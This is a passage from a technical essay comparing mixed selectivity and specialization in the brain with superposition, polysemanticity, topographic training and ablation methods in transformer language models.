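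The prefrontal recordings covered 24 conditions, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to label the conditions "yes" or "no". The number of these labelings that a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that the cells' activity occupies. Cells that each responded to one variable could supply at most 8 dimensions: three for the first object, three for the second, one for the kind of test and one for a constant level of firing. The population approached the maximum of 24, but only after the researchers added artificial cells to the recorded ones, which they made by exchanging the object labels in real cells' responses.

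The number of dimensions also fell when the monkeys made mistakes, although a decoder could still identify both objects from the cells' activity. The difference between correct and incorrect trials disappeared when the researchers removed the non-linear part of each cell's response. These results would fit the idea that the monkeys needed the combinations to respond correctly, but a lapse of attention could have caused both the errors and the change in activity.

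Posani and colleagues worked out how cell types limit this benefit. They measured dimensions with the participation ratio, which is high when activity varies by similar amounts in many directions and low when one or two directions dominate. For M conditions and k types of cell placed at random, its largest expected value is

Mk(1 + s²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + s²)²]

where s is the spread of cells within a type compared with the spread between types. If four types contain identical cells, s is 0, and 16 conditions give about 3 dimensions. The four types act like four large cells. If cells vary as much within a type as the types vary from one another, s is 1 and the limit rises to about 8. Diverse responses can therefore add dimensions even when cells do fall into types.

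In nearly all the mouse regions, a linear decoder could read at least 90% of the ways of splitting the conditions into two groups. A split counted as readable if the decoder reached 65% accuracy, when guessing gives 50%. The test covered only the conditions that each region distinguished, which ranged from 5 to 16 in number.

This account explains only non-linear mixing, and some studies have found little of it. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports limited non-linear selectivity in both areas, but more in the prefrontal one. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* found that prefrontal cells combined information about location and reward mostly by adding, and that cells more sensitive to one also tended to be more sensitive to the other. Additive mixing gives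 a readout no new dimensions, so it needs another explanation.

### Three features in two dimensions

Superposition works in the opposite direction, since it fits more features into a space than the space has dimensions. Suppose a network has to represent three features with only two numbers. It can give each feature a direction at 120 degrees to the other two:

u₁ = (1, 0)

u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)

u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

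The network represents the features by adding these vectors together, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. It reads a feature by taking the dot product of the sum with that feature's direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others, so when only one feature is active, the other two readings are negative. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these false readings.

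| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The scheme recovers a single active feature perfectly. It recovers two equally strong features at half strength, can lose a weak feature beside a strong one, and recovers nothing when three are equally strong. It therefore works only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 5% of the cases where any is. If each is active half the time, that figure rises to 57%.

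The first of the two numbers responds to all three features, so a researcher who recorded it would call it polysemantic. Its response to two features together is the sum of its responses to each. By contrast, the a × b cell responds only when both variables are present. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to two things could therefore present each alone and then both together. An additive response would fit superposition, while a response specific to the pair would suggest a computation. The test is harder to interpret after a ReLU, which can make a unit that only adds its inputs look non-additive.

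Transformers have the same reason as brains to compute products. Each layer reads the residual stream through weighted sums, and no such sum can give XOR if the stream contains only a and b. An MLP neuron can supply the missing product. For inputs of 0 and 1, a ReLU neuron that computes a + b − 1 and sets negative values to zero outputs a × b, and a gated neuron multiplies two numbers directly. Mixed selectivity in the cortex and conjunctions in an MLP layer can therefore have the same explanation. But a neuron that fires only when two things occur together has a single, fairly simple description, so interpretability researchers would not usually call it polysemantic.

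In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) proposes that some neurons that look polysemantic are computing combinations of features. On this view, a neuron that responds to "late" and "party" might be computing something like "fashionable". Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open language model. Claflin then trained a second small model to predict what the autoencoder had missed, using weighted sums of the autoencoder's features and products of pairs of features.

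The second model removed 23.4% of the autoencoder's error, but the sums accounted for 95.5% of that improvement and the products for 4.5%. In a later version, Claflin trained all the parts together. Adding the sums then reduced the distortion of the language model's next-word predictions by 50.9%, and adding both sums and products reduced it by 51.9%. So most of what the autoencoder missed could have been ordinary features that a larger dictionary would find.

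These numbers give the proposal little support, but they don't refute it. If an earlier layer has already computed "fashionable" and added it to the residual stream as one more vector, a method that looks for sums would count it as part of the additive component. Examining the stream at one layer therefore can't show how many of its features began as combinations.

### Noise in cells and interference in transformers

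Cortical cells are noisy. If an experimenter repeats the same stimulus, a cell might fire 8 spikes the first time and 13 the next. In many cells, the variance of the spike count is roughly equal to its mean, so a cell that averages 10 spikes has a standard deviation of about 3.2. Averaging over 25 repeats, or over 25 similar cells with independent noise, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6.

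Mixing can also reduce the effect of noise. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that brains may use non-linear mixing to transmit information reliably through noisy neurons.

In a small example of how this could work, two variables have two values each, and four cells can fire a total of 20 spikes at a time. In a separate code, each cell stands for one value of one variable, so two cells are active and each fires 10 spikes. In a combined code, each cell stands for one of the four combinations, so a single cell fires all 20. If one variable changes, the separate code shifts 10 spikes from one cell to another, while the combined code shifts 20. This doubles the signal but increases the noise by a factor of only about 1.4, so the combined code is about 1.4 times better at distinguishing the two cases.

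Coding three variables with ten values each takes 30 cells if the variables are coded separately, but 1,000 if every combination has its own cell. The second scheme might suit a brain with plenty of cells and a limited supply of spikes, but it would not suit a network short of neurons.

Non-linear mixing does not protect against every disturbance. The group that analysed the monkeys' prefrontal cells calculated that strongly non-linear cells are more sensitive than single-variable cells to influences unrelated to the task. If such an influence affects many cells at once, as a change in alertness might, averaging over cells doesn't remove it. Mixing could therefore protect against the independent noise of single cells and still leave the code vulnerable to shared disturbances.

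A transformer's activations have no comparable noise when the model runs. Apart from tiny rounding differences, the same text gives the same activations every time. Superposition introduces a different kind of error, which is interference from other active features. Suppose feature 1 has strength x₁ and direction u₁, and k other features are active with strengths x₂, x₃ and so on. Each direction has length 1. Reading feature 1 gives

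u₁ · h = x₁ + x₂(u₁ · u₂) + x₃(u₁ · u₃) + …

Everything after x₁ is interference. To estimate its size, suppose that the directions are random. We can choose coordinates so that u₂ lies along the first axis, which makes u₁ · u₂ the first coordinate of u₁. The squares of the d coordinates of u₁ add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. The dot products are equally likely to be positive or negative, so their squares add. If all the other features have strength 1, the k terms together have a mean square of k/d, and the typical interference is

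√(k/d)

Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. With 40 other features active, the typical interference is √(40/4,096), or about 0.10, so a feature of strength 1 would usually measure between 0.9 and 1.1.

Even small interference matters when a network has many features. Suppose it has a million and treats any feature with a reading above 0.5 as present. With 40 active, an absent feature would pass that threshold about once in five million readings, which gives roughly one false reading for every five tokens. With 400 active, the typical interference rises to 0.31, and about 55,000 absent features would appear present at every token. These figures are only a guide, because a network can arrange its directions to interfere less than random ones, but they show why superposition depends on few features being active at once.

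Unlike spike noise, interference in a transformer is the same every time the model runs on a given text, so an interference of 0.10 stays at 0.10 even after averaging 100 runs. Averaging over different texts that contain the feature helps, because the interference from their other features varies and partly cancels. Even this fails to separate two features that nearly always occur together. Researchers who apply neuroscientists' methods for noisy recordings to transformers therefore need to average over varied texts instead of repeated runs.

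Unlike noise, interference is also predictable. Anyone who knew every direction and every active feature could calculate and subtract it. A later layer can do something similar, as the ReLU did in the example with three features.

### Firing rates can't be negative

Neurons use energy to fire, and their firing rates can't be negative. In 2023, James Whittington, Will Dorrell and colleagues showed that these two constraints together can favour neurons that each represent one independent variable.

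Suppose two variables, x and y, each vary between −1 and 1, with every combination equally likely. A separate code uses one cell for x and one for y. Firing rates can't be negative, so each cell needs a baseline of 1, and the cells fire at x + 1 and y + 1. A mixed code uses the sum and difference, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Both codes carry the same information, and a linear readout can recover x and y equally well from either. But the sum falls to −1.41 when x and y are both −1, and the difference falls to the same value when x is −1 and y is 1, so each mixed cell needs a baseline of 1.41.

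If energy grows with the square of the firing rate, the separate code uses an average of 2.67 units of energy and the mixed code uses 4.67. The mixed code uses more because its cells need a higher baseline firing rate to cover extremes that they reach only occasionally.

Dorrell and colleagues later found that the important condition is which combinations of values occur, not whether the variables are statistically independent. Suppose x and y are never extreme together, so that their absolute values never add up to more than 1. The mixed cells then never fall below −0.71, so they need a baseline of only 0.71, while the separate cells still need 1.

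| Which combinations occur | Energy of the separate code | Energy of the mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of x and y | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Never both extreme | 2.33 | 1.33 |

The mouse task did not meet the theory's condition for separation, so the finding that most mouse cortex lacks separate functional types may not conflict with the theory. Some combinations of variables hardly ever occurred in the task. For instance, when the image had mostly been appearing on the right and appeared there again, the mice very rarely turned the wheel as if it were on the left. The theory also assumes that the brain only needs to recover the variables themselves. If downstream cells also need the variables' XOR, the cortex needs some mixing, even if mixing is less efficient.

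Zhang and colleagues' recordings are harder to reconcile with the theory, because the cells mixed body part, side and strategy even though all eight combinations occurred equally often in the experiment. A supporter could answer that the woman's cells took on their roles over a lifetime of movements, in which the combinations were far from equally common. No one has measured how common each combination was over her life, so the answer can't be tested on this data.

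Neither constraint applies to a transformer's residual stream. Its values can be negative, so it needs no baseline. The separate and mixed codes then have the same sum of squares, so a penalty on large activations wouldn't favor either. A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative, but the computer does essentially the same multiplications whether the activation is 0 or 5. Training often includes a mild penalty on large weights, but that is different from a penalty on activity. The energy argument is therefore no reason to expect MLP neurons to be either as specialized or as mixed as cortical cells. Specialization may still appear in artificial networks for other reasons.

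### Mixing without a purpose

Every explanation above involves a benefit, such as a simpler readout, more features, less noise or lower energy use. Some mixing might instead occur simply because nothing prevents it.

Random wiring is an obvious source of such mixing in a brain. Anne Churchland, a neurobiologist who helped to produce the mouse recordings, told The Transmitter that a brain is easier to organize if it doesn't need "precise targeting of axons", the fibres that carry a cell's output. A cell that receives inputs from a random selection of cells and then applies a threshold will respond to arbitrary combinations of those inputs. Posani and colleagues point out that random connections with a non-linear response already produce high-dimensional activity in artificial networks.

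Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that models with fixed random connections accounted for only part of the mixing in monkeys' prefrontal cells. The match improved when they adjusted the network with a rule inspired by Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between cells that are active together. Experience seems to modify mixing that random wiring already produces. If so, the usefulness of mixing to a readout doesn't show that evolution or learning produced it for that purpose.

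Artificial networks also start from random weights, so by chance some features begin with their largest weight on the same neuron. A penalty on activity during training, or noise in the hidden layer, can then strengthen this overlap instead of removing it. Lecomte and colleagues call the result incidental polysemanticity, and they found it in networks that had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

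If n features each settle on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that share a neuron is n(n − 1)/2m. With 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, about 50 pairs would share one. In a network whose hidden units can be negative, training doesn't necessarily separate these pairs. If two features use the same neuron with the same sign, each triggers a false reading of the other, and training will tend to push them apart. If their signs are opposite, each makes the other's reading negative, and a ReLU at the output removes the error. About half of the 50 pairs would start with opposite signs and could stay together without harming the network's performance.

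Capacity pressure and chance collisions are hard to tell apart by counting mixed neurons, because both should make mixed neurons rarer as a layer gets wider. Cammarata's small versions of an image network had broader neurons but not more arbitrary ones, which fits neither explanation well. Retraining with a different random seed is more informative. If two features share a neuron because of chance at initialization, a new seed should usually separate them, although other pairs will then collide. Superposition would persist under every seed as long as the network had more features than neurons, but the particular features that share a neuron could change.

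Chance collisions could also produce gated neurons whose positive and negative activations are unrelated, but the gate's arithmetic is enough to explain these neurons.

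## What changes when a network has no physical layout?

Fibres connect cortical cells, and longer fibres take up more room, use more energy and delay signals more. These constraints affect where different kinds of cell lie in the cortex, and some of what neuroscientists have learned about reuse depends on them. Transformers have no equivalent constraints, so findings that rely on distance need separate checking there.

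### Why position matters in the cortex

The usual measure of wiring cost adds up the length of every connection, weighted by its strength:

wiring cost = Σ s_ij × d_ij

Here s_ij is the strength of the connection between cells i and j, and d_ij is the distance between them. *The Wiring Economy Principle* applies this measure to whole regions of the human brain, on the grounds that the skull limits the volume of fibres and that building and maintaining them uses energy roughly in proportion to that volume. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) uses the same sum for a fruit fly, with the number of synapses between two cells as s_ij.

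Suppose four cells lie in a row, 1 mm apart. Cells A and B share ten connections, C and D share ten, and B and C share one. In the order A, B, C, D, the total wiring is 10 + 10 + 1 = 21 mm. In the order A, C, B, D, each group of ten connections spans 2 mm, so the total is 20 + 20 + 1 = 41 mm. The same circuit needs almost twice as much fibre in the second layout.

Keeping wiring short therefore favours placing cells that work together near each other. Researchers use this to explain the maps in the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond most to edges at similar angles, and the patches further along the visual pathway that respond mainly to faces. Wiring length is probably not the only cause, since development and the statistics of what an animal sees may also contribute.

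The brain's wiring is also not as short as it could be. *Efficient Physical Embedding of Topologically Complex Information Processing Networks* describes computer experiments that rewired several networks, including human brain networks, to minimize their total wiring length. The wiring could always be made shorter, but this reduced the networks' topological dimension, a measure of how complex the pattern of connections is. Some long connections apparently add enough complexity to justify the extra wiring.

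### Reordering a transformer's neurons

In a transformer, the order of the neurons within an MLP layer makes no difference. Stack the neurons' input weights as the rows of a matrix W, their constants as a list b and their output vectors as the columns of a matrix V. The layer then computes

MLP(h′) = V σ(W h′ + b)

A permutation matrix P reorders a list, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order, so PᵀP changes nothing. Reordering the rows of W, the entries of b and the columns of V in the same way gives

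V Pᵀ σ(P W h′ + P b) = V Pᵀ P σ(W h′ + b) = V σ(W h′ + b)

The first step works because σ acts on each neuron separately, so reordering the neurons before or after applying σ gives the same result. The same argument holds for a gated layer if both sets of input weights are reordered in the same way. The output is identical, apart from tiny rounding differences from adding the same numbers in a different order.

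Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the function it computes, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders. In a larger layer, neuron 501 is therefore no closer to neuron 502 than to neuron 3,000. The chips that run the model have wiring, but its length doesn't depend on which row of a matrix holds which neuron.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, point out that the usual penalties on weights also stay the same when neurons are reordered, so nothing in ordinary training favours one layout over another. They conjecture that brains are more modular than artificial networks because brains lack this symmetry.

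Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, tested part of this idea on recurrent networks, in which neurons pass signals back to one another at each time step. The networks learned 20 simple cognitive tasks, and their 400 neurons had positions on a square grid. After ordinary training, neurons with similar functions were no closer together than in 10,000 random rearrangements. This was also true when training penalized only the size of the weights, but neurons with similar functions did end up closer together when the penalty grew with the distance between connected neurons.

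### The order that remains

A transformer still has some structure that researchers can't rearrange freely.

| Structure | What it restricts | What researchers can still reorder |
|---|---|---|
| Layer depth | A layer reads only what earlier layers added to the residual stream | Neurons within one layer |
| Token position | Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones | Nothing, because the text sets the order |
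| Attention heads | Each head has its own weights for choosing and copying information | Whole heads within a layer |
| Expert routing | An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to it | Whole experts, if the router's weights move to match |

Heads and experts resemble brain regions in that they are groups. For example, the neurons in one expert all process the same selection of tokens. But these groups have no distances between them, so head 1 is no nearer to head 2 than to head 12. Layer depth is the closest thing to a distance because it has a direction and can be large or small. However, a layer can read from distant earlier layers as easily as from nearby ones.

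### Giving an artificial network a layout

Researchers can test what layout does by imposing one. They assign each neuron a position and add a wiring cost to the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = task loss + γ × Σ |w_ij| × d_ij

Here w_ij is the weight between neurons i and j, and γ sets the penalty's strength. If every distance were 1, this would be an ordinary penalty on weight size.

In 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to train spatially embedded recurrent networks. Their version also multiplied each term by communicability, a measure of how easily signals can travel between two neurons by all routes. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024), Sheeran, Ham and colleagues continued that work with networks of 100 neurons arranged in a 5 by 5 by 4 box. Each network was shown a goal in one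 corner of a grid and, after a delay, had to choose whichever of two options was closer to it. Spatially embedded networks divided into more distinct modules than networks with an ordinary weight penalty. Their longer connections also tended to have smaller weights, with a correlation between length and weight of −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end.

Later work made the distances more realistic. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) treats distance as a delay between spiking neurons. It also found that a distance penalty produced modules, although it was unclear what the clusters of neighbouring neurons did. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) used the measured positions of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. Its networks learned three decision tasks better with these positions than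 with a regular grid. Starting weights based on the neurons' recorded activity helped more, but it made no significant difference whether each neuron kept its own weights or received a shuffled set.

Topoformer, TopoLM and Topo-Omni imposed layouts on transformers that process language. They used different constraints, and none directly penalized the length of connections.

An attention head decides which tokens to read by comparing a list of numbers from one token, the query, with a list from another, the key. *Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) arranges both lists on grids and compares each number in the key with a small neighbourhood of the query. It also limits the head's output to local connections. Each layer has only one head, so that any map would form within a single head. In the final layer of a 16-layer model, nearby units came to share preferences for sentences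 about living or non-living things, concrete or abstract ideas, and seeing or moving. Preferences for grammatical over ungrammatical sentences were much weaker.

**TopoLM.** Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed the 784 outputs of each attention and MLP layer on a 28 by 28 grid. For small neighbourhoods of the grid, they added a spatial loss:

spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, 1/d))

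In this formula, r contains the correlation between the activations of each pair of units, and 1/d contains how close each pair is. The loss is lowest when nearby units respond alike and distant units don't. Rathi and colleagues use this loss as a stand-in for wiring length because it takes little computation.

TopoLM, which was trained with a spatial loss, developed clusters of units that preferred nouns or verbs. Moran's I, a measure of clustering that is near 0 when neighbouring values are unrelated and near 1 when they are very similar, was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in an otherwise identical model without the spatial loss. As in human scans, the clusters were clear for concrete words and weak or absent for abstract ones. This match is a better test of the model than the existence of clusters, which the loss directly encourages.

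The same study shows that fMRI can exaggerate clustering. Simulating fMRI's blur raised Moran's I to 0.81 in TopoLM, but also to 0.60 in the model without the spatial loss. That model's units have no meaningful positions, so most of its apparent clustering came from the blur.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) introduces Topo-Omni, which is based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an open model that handles images, sound and text. Topo-Omni places all its layers on one continuous sheet, whereas earlier topographic transformers had a separate map for each layer. After each layer, a trained matrix maps the activations to positions on the sheet, and its inverse returns them to the residual stream. The researchers fine-tuned the model with a spatial loss like TopoLM's, using 4,364 videos with captions written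 by the original Qwen model.

Clusters emerged for faces, scenes, objects, written words, speech, voices, language, difficult arithmetic, and reasoning about other people's beliefs. Some units formed smooth maps of position in the visual field and of sound frequency. The model lacked some features of the visual cortex, such as clear pinwheels, the arrangements in which cells' preferred edge angles rotate around a point.

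The table compares each model with a version that had no imposed layout. It also includes an image-classifying transformer that Ranka and colleagues trained to test whether layout makes networks easier to interpret.

| Model | Test | Score with layout | Score without layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topoformer | GLUE, a set of language tasks | 75.3 | 76.9 |
| TopoLM | BLiMP, a test of grammar | 0.71 | 0.76 |
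| TopoLM | GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Topo-Omni | OmniBench, questions that combine images and sound | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Ranka and colleagues' model | ImageNet-100, image classification | 59.6% | 61.2% |

The Topoformer comparison understates the total drop in performance, because a standard model with several heads scored 78.1. The Topo-Omni result is also less surprising than it looks, because its researchers added the layout to a model that already worked, initialized each new matrix to change almost nothing, and trained the model to imitate the original's captions. The result doesn't show that a model trained from scratch with a single sheet would do as well.

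### Tidier placement or less mixing?

The symmetry argument suggests that giving a network a physical layout could leave single units as mixed as before. If every neuron in a trained network kept its weights but moved next to the neurons it connects to most strongly, the connections would get shorter, but the network's output and what each neuron responds to would stay the same. Liu, Gan and Tegmark swap neurons' positions in this way during training, because the usual small adjustments to weights can leave a network stuck with long connections.

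The evidence from Topo-Omni suggests that the spatial loss mainly changes where selective units sit. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the same tests on a copy of the model fine-tuned without that loss. The copy had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered across the sheet. Topoformer gives a similar result. Its activations for different categories of sentence overlapped heavily, as they do in ordinary models, and Binhuraib and colleagues name polysemanticity as a remaining obstacle to interpreting it.

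Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, tested this question directly by adding a penalty to the attention layers of a vision transformer during training. The penalty came from *TopoNets* (2025), which applied it to both language and vision models. The method lays out a layer's output units on a sheet and treats each unit's input weights as its depth. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the weights of neighbouring units, so neighbours come to compute similar things. They trained three copies of the model at each strength of the penalty.

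Each unit's selectivity was scored from 0 (it responds equally to all 100 image classes) to 1 (it responds to only one). The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with it, a difference well within the noise. The features of a sparse autoencoder were no more selective either. But a test based on 100 object classes would miss a unit that became more selective for a texture or a part of an object.

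The autoencoder gave one possible sign of less superposition. In the networks trained with the strongest penalty, an average of 11% fewer autoencoder features were active at each token. But those networks were also less accurate, and across all nine trained networks, accuracy alone accounted for 72% of the variation in the number of active features. Ranka and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive.

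The penalty did seem to change what groups of units do. For each of 20 classes, the researchers took the 16 units that responded most, copied their activations from an image of that class into the model's processing of another image, and measured the effect on the class score. These units had 1.68 times the effect of 16 random units in the ordinary model, and 2.79 times the effect in the model with the strongest penalty.

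Ranka and colleagues describe this as a concentration of causal effect in spatial clusters, which is a stronger claim than their data support. They chose the 16 units by activation, not position, and with the penalty these units were still spread over nearly the whole sheet. The average distance between them was 9.95 grid steps, compared with 10.60 in the ordinary model and 10.62 for random units. The 60 measurements at each strength also come from only three trained networks, and a comparison of the three averages was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

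A distance penalty can also change what single units encode. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement of the 2023 spatially embedded networks, individual nodes came to encode a mixture of task properties, such as several locations, instead of one property each. The wiring cost accompanied more mixing in these networks, whereas the energy cost of firing can favour separation.

By contrast, Liu, Gan and Tegmark found cleaner units in very small networks. One network had to compute two formulas that used different inputs, and the penalty split it into two parts, one for each formula. In another, the only three active neurons in one layer corresponded to the three squared values that the answers shared. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. The formulas could be computed separately, but a network has to combine a remembered goal with the options to choose the nearer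 one. The penalty removes weak connections as well as shortening the rest, so some of the separation in the small networks may be due to sparsity rather than distance.

None of the four transformers in the table had MLP neurons on its sheet. Topoformer arranged parts of the attention mechanism, TopoLM and Topo-Omni arranged the outputs of whole layers, and Ranka and colleagues arranged attention outputs. The results give little evidence that layout reduces mixing in transformers, and they don't directly test MLP neurons, which are at the centre of the debate over polysemanticity.

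### Recent abilities and scattered regions

Anderson predicted that more recently evolved functions would use more widely scattered brain regions. When a function evolves late, many useful circuits already exist in different parts of the cortex, and the ones it needs are unlikely to be neighbours. He compared language with vision as an example.

Testing the prediction in a transformer would require substitutes for both recency and distance. The point in training when a model acquires an ability could stand in for recency, but distance is harder to replace.

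One possible measure of scatter in a transformer is how widely an ability's neurons are spread across layers. But layers run in order, so an ability that takes several steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, needs several layers no matter when the model learned it. It would look more scattered than a one-step ability learned at the same time. A researcher could compare only abilities with the same number of steps, but scatter would still not be evidence of reuse, because a transformer saves nothing by using adjacent layers.

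Graph distance, the number of connections on the shortest path between two parts, does even worse. Because every layer writes to the residual stream and all later layers can read it, any MLP neuron connects in one step to any neuron in a later layer. The distance is therefore 1 for almost every pair, except that two neurons in the same layer have no path between them.

A researcher could instead define distance by connection strength, with stronger connections counting as shorter. But then parts that work closely together would be close by definition, and the measure would describe how the ability works without showing how hard it was to assemble.

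A network with an imposed layout has distances between its neurons, so researchers could use it to test Anderson's reasoning about wiring. They would have to train it on one task after another, with the distance penalty on throughout, and check whether later tasks used more scattered neurons. The existing models don't provide this test, because Liu, Khona and colleagues trained their networks on all 20 tasks together, and Topo-Omni had its abilities before it was given a layout.

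One part of Anderson's idea doesn't depend on physical distance. If models build late abilities from existing parts, the neurons that support a late ability should often support earlier ones too. Researchers can measure that overlap in an ordinary transformer.

### Lesions and neighbouring tissue

Much of what neuroscientists know about the causal role of brain regions comes from studying damage. Strokes and injuries destroy neighboring tissue regardless of its function, so a patient can lose two abilities at once because those abilities depend on adjacent tissue rather than the same tissue.

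The two-patch example shows how often this could happen. Suppose a language patch and an arithmetic patch, each 6 mm wide, lie side by side on a line and share no cells. A lesion of width L can fall anywhere along the line. It touches at least one patch over a range of 12 + L millimetres and touches both over a range of L millimetres. Among lesions that touch either patch, the share that touch both is therefore

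L / (12 + L)

This is 25% for a 4 mm lesion, 50% for a 12 mm lesion and 75% for a 36 mm lesion. Large lesions would usually affect both abilities even though the two patches have nothing in common. Electrical stimulation has a similar problem because the current spreads through nearby tissue.

Researchers can ablate any set of units in a transformer, whereas a surgeon needs the units to be neighbours. AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% of Topo-Omni's face-selective units that responded most strongly to faces. The model almost entirely lost its ability to identify faces but kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. The researchers present the model's compact clusters as an advantage because such clusters suit the kind of intervention that works on brains. But they acknowledge that the same kind of units can be selected and switched off in a model with no layout.

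Without a physical layout, damage to adjacent tissue can't explain why switching off a single MLP neuron harms both translation and arithmetic. A similar explanation is possible if a researcher ablates a whole head, layer or expert, since any of these may contain separate components for the two abilities.

Ablating a direction in the residual stream, instead of a neuron, affects other features according to their angle to that direction. Features in superposition are not quite at right angles, so removing one takes away part of the others. In the example of three features at 120 degrees, removing the first feature's direction reduces the reading of the second from 1 to 0.75. The fraction lost is the square of the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It averages about 0.02% for two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers, but is about half for two features with a cosine of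 0.7. Features that point in similar directions are therefore most at risk, and a researcher who knows the directions can calculate the loss before the ablation.

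## Does specialization appear without wiring or energy costs?

The brain can save both wiring and energy by specializing. Neural activity uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and giving each kind of task its own cells keeps most cells quiet at any moment. If these savings were the only reason people have separate regions for language and for thinking about other minds, transformers should have no similar division, because their training doesn't penalize distance or activity.

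Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for the division in six models and found it. They conclude that energy costs are not necessary for specialization. Their result doesn't show how much these costs contribute to specialization in the cortex, where they do apply.

Hints of this had already appeared in smaller networks. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained a vision network to recognise both faces and objects, and it developed a separate subnetwork for each, although nothing in its design required it to.

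### Localizers for language models

The localizer that finds a person's language regions by comparing sentences with nonwords also works on a transformer. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 240 sentences and 240 strings of nonwords, all twelve items long. They recorded the residual stream after every layer and treated each coordinate at each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in a model the size of Llama 3 8B. They called the units whose activation differed most between sentences and nonwords the model's "language network".

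When the researchers set the top 1% of these units to zero, the models stopped producing sensible text. Mistral 7B, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool". Removing the same number of randomly chosen units did little harm. Unlike people who lose their language regions, who can often still calculate, these models could no longer do any task given in words.

The method worked less well for other abilities. The researchers looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They looked for units for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

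Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. A few units in a transformer have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A localizer that selects units by large differences in activation will tend to pick these outliers, and setting them to zero disrupts a model whatever their role. The localizer may therefore have picked units that the model needs for everything.

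Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the reasoning and theory-of-mind tests on 11 language models and 5 that also handle images. On average, removing the selected 1% of units did no more damage than removing random ones. On three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing the units selected by the arithmetic localizer did more damage than removing those selected by the theory-of-mind localizer. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage.

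### How attribution patching works

Han and colleagues used a method that measures both a unit's activity and its influence on the answer. It starts with a minimal pair, two nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, the model should prefer "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table".

The most direct test of a neuron would be to run the model on the first prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the second prompt, and see how far the preference for "are" falls. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million MLP neurons, so this would take 2.3 million runs for each pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

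1. Run the model on both prompts and record every neuron's activation.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's preference for "are" over "is" with respect to each activation, meaning how fast the preference changes as that activation changes. One backward pass through the network gives all the gradients.
3. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient.

If m is the preference and a is a neuron's activation, its score is

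score = (a_original − a_alternative) × ∂m/∂a

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the preference for "are". Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron with the same activations but no influence on the verb scores 0. A neuron that is equally active in both prompts also scores 0, even if it strongly promotes verbs of any kind. The method removes whatever the two prompts share, as brain imaging studies do when they subtract the activity in one condition from the activity in another.

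The score assumes that the preference changes in proportion to the activation, which is only approximately true. Han and colleagues therefore also intervened on the neurons directly.

### Four domains in six models

Han and colleagues wrote or collected 46 tasks in four domains that engage different networks in the human brain. Language tasks tested grammar, word forms and word meanings. Formal reasoning tasks covered arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Physical reasoning tasks included predicting whether an object would float or break, and social reasoning tasks included inferring what someone feels or wants. The six models had between 24 and 123 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families.

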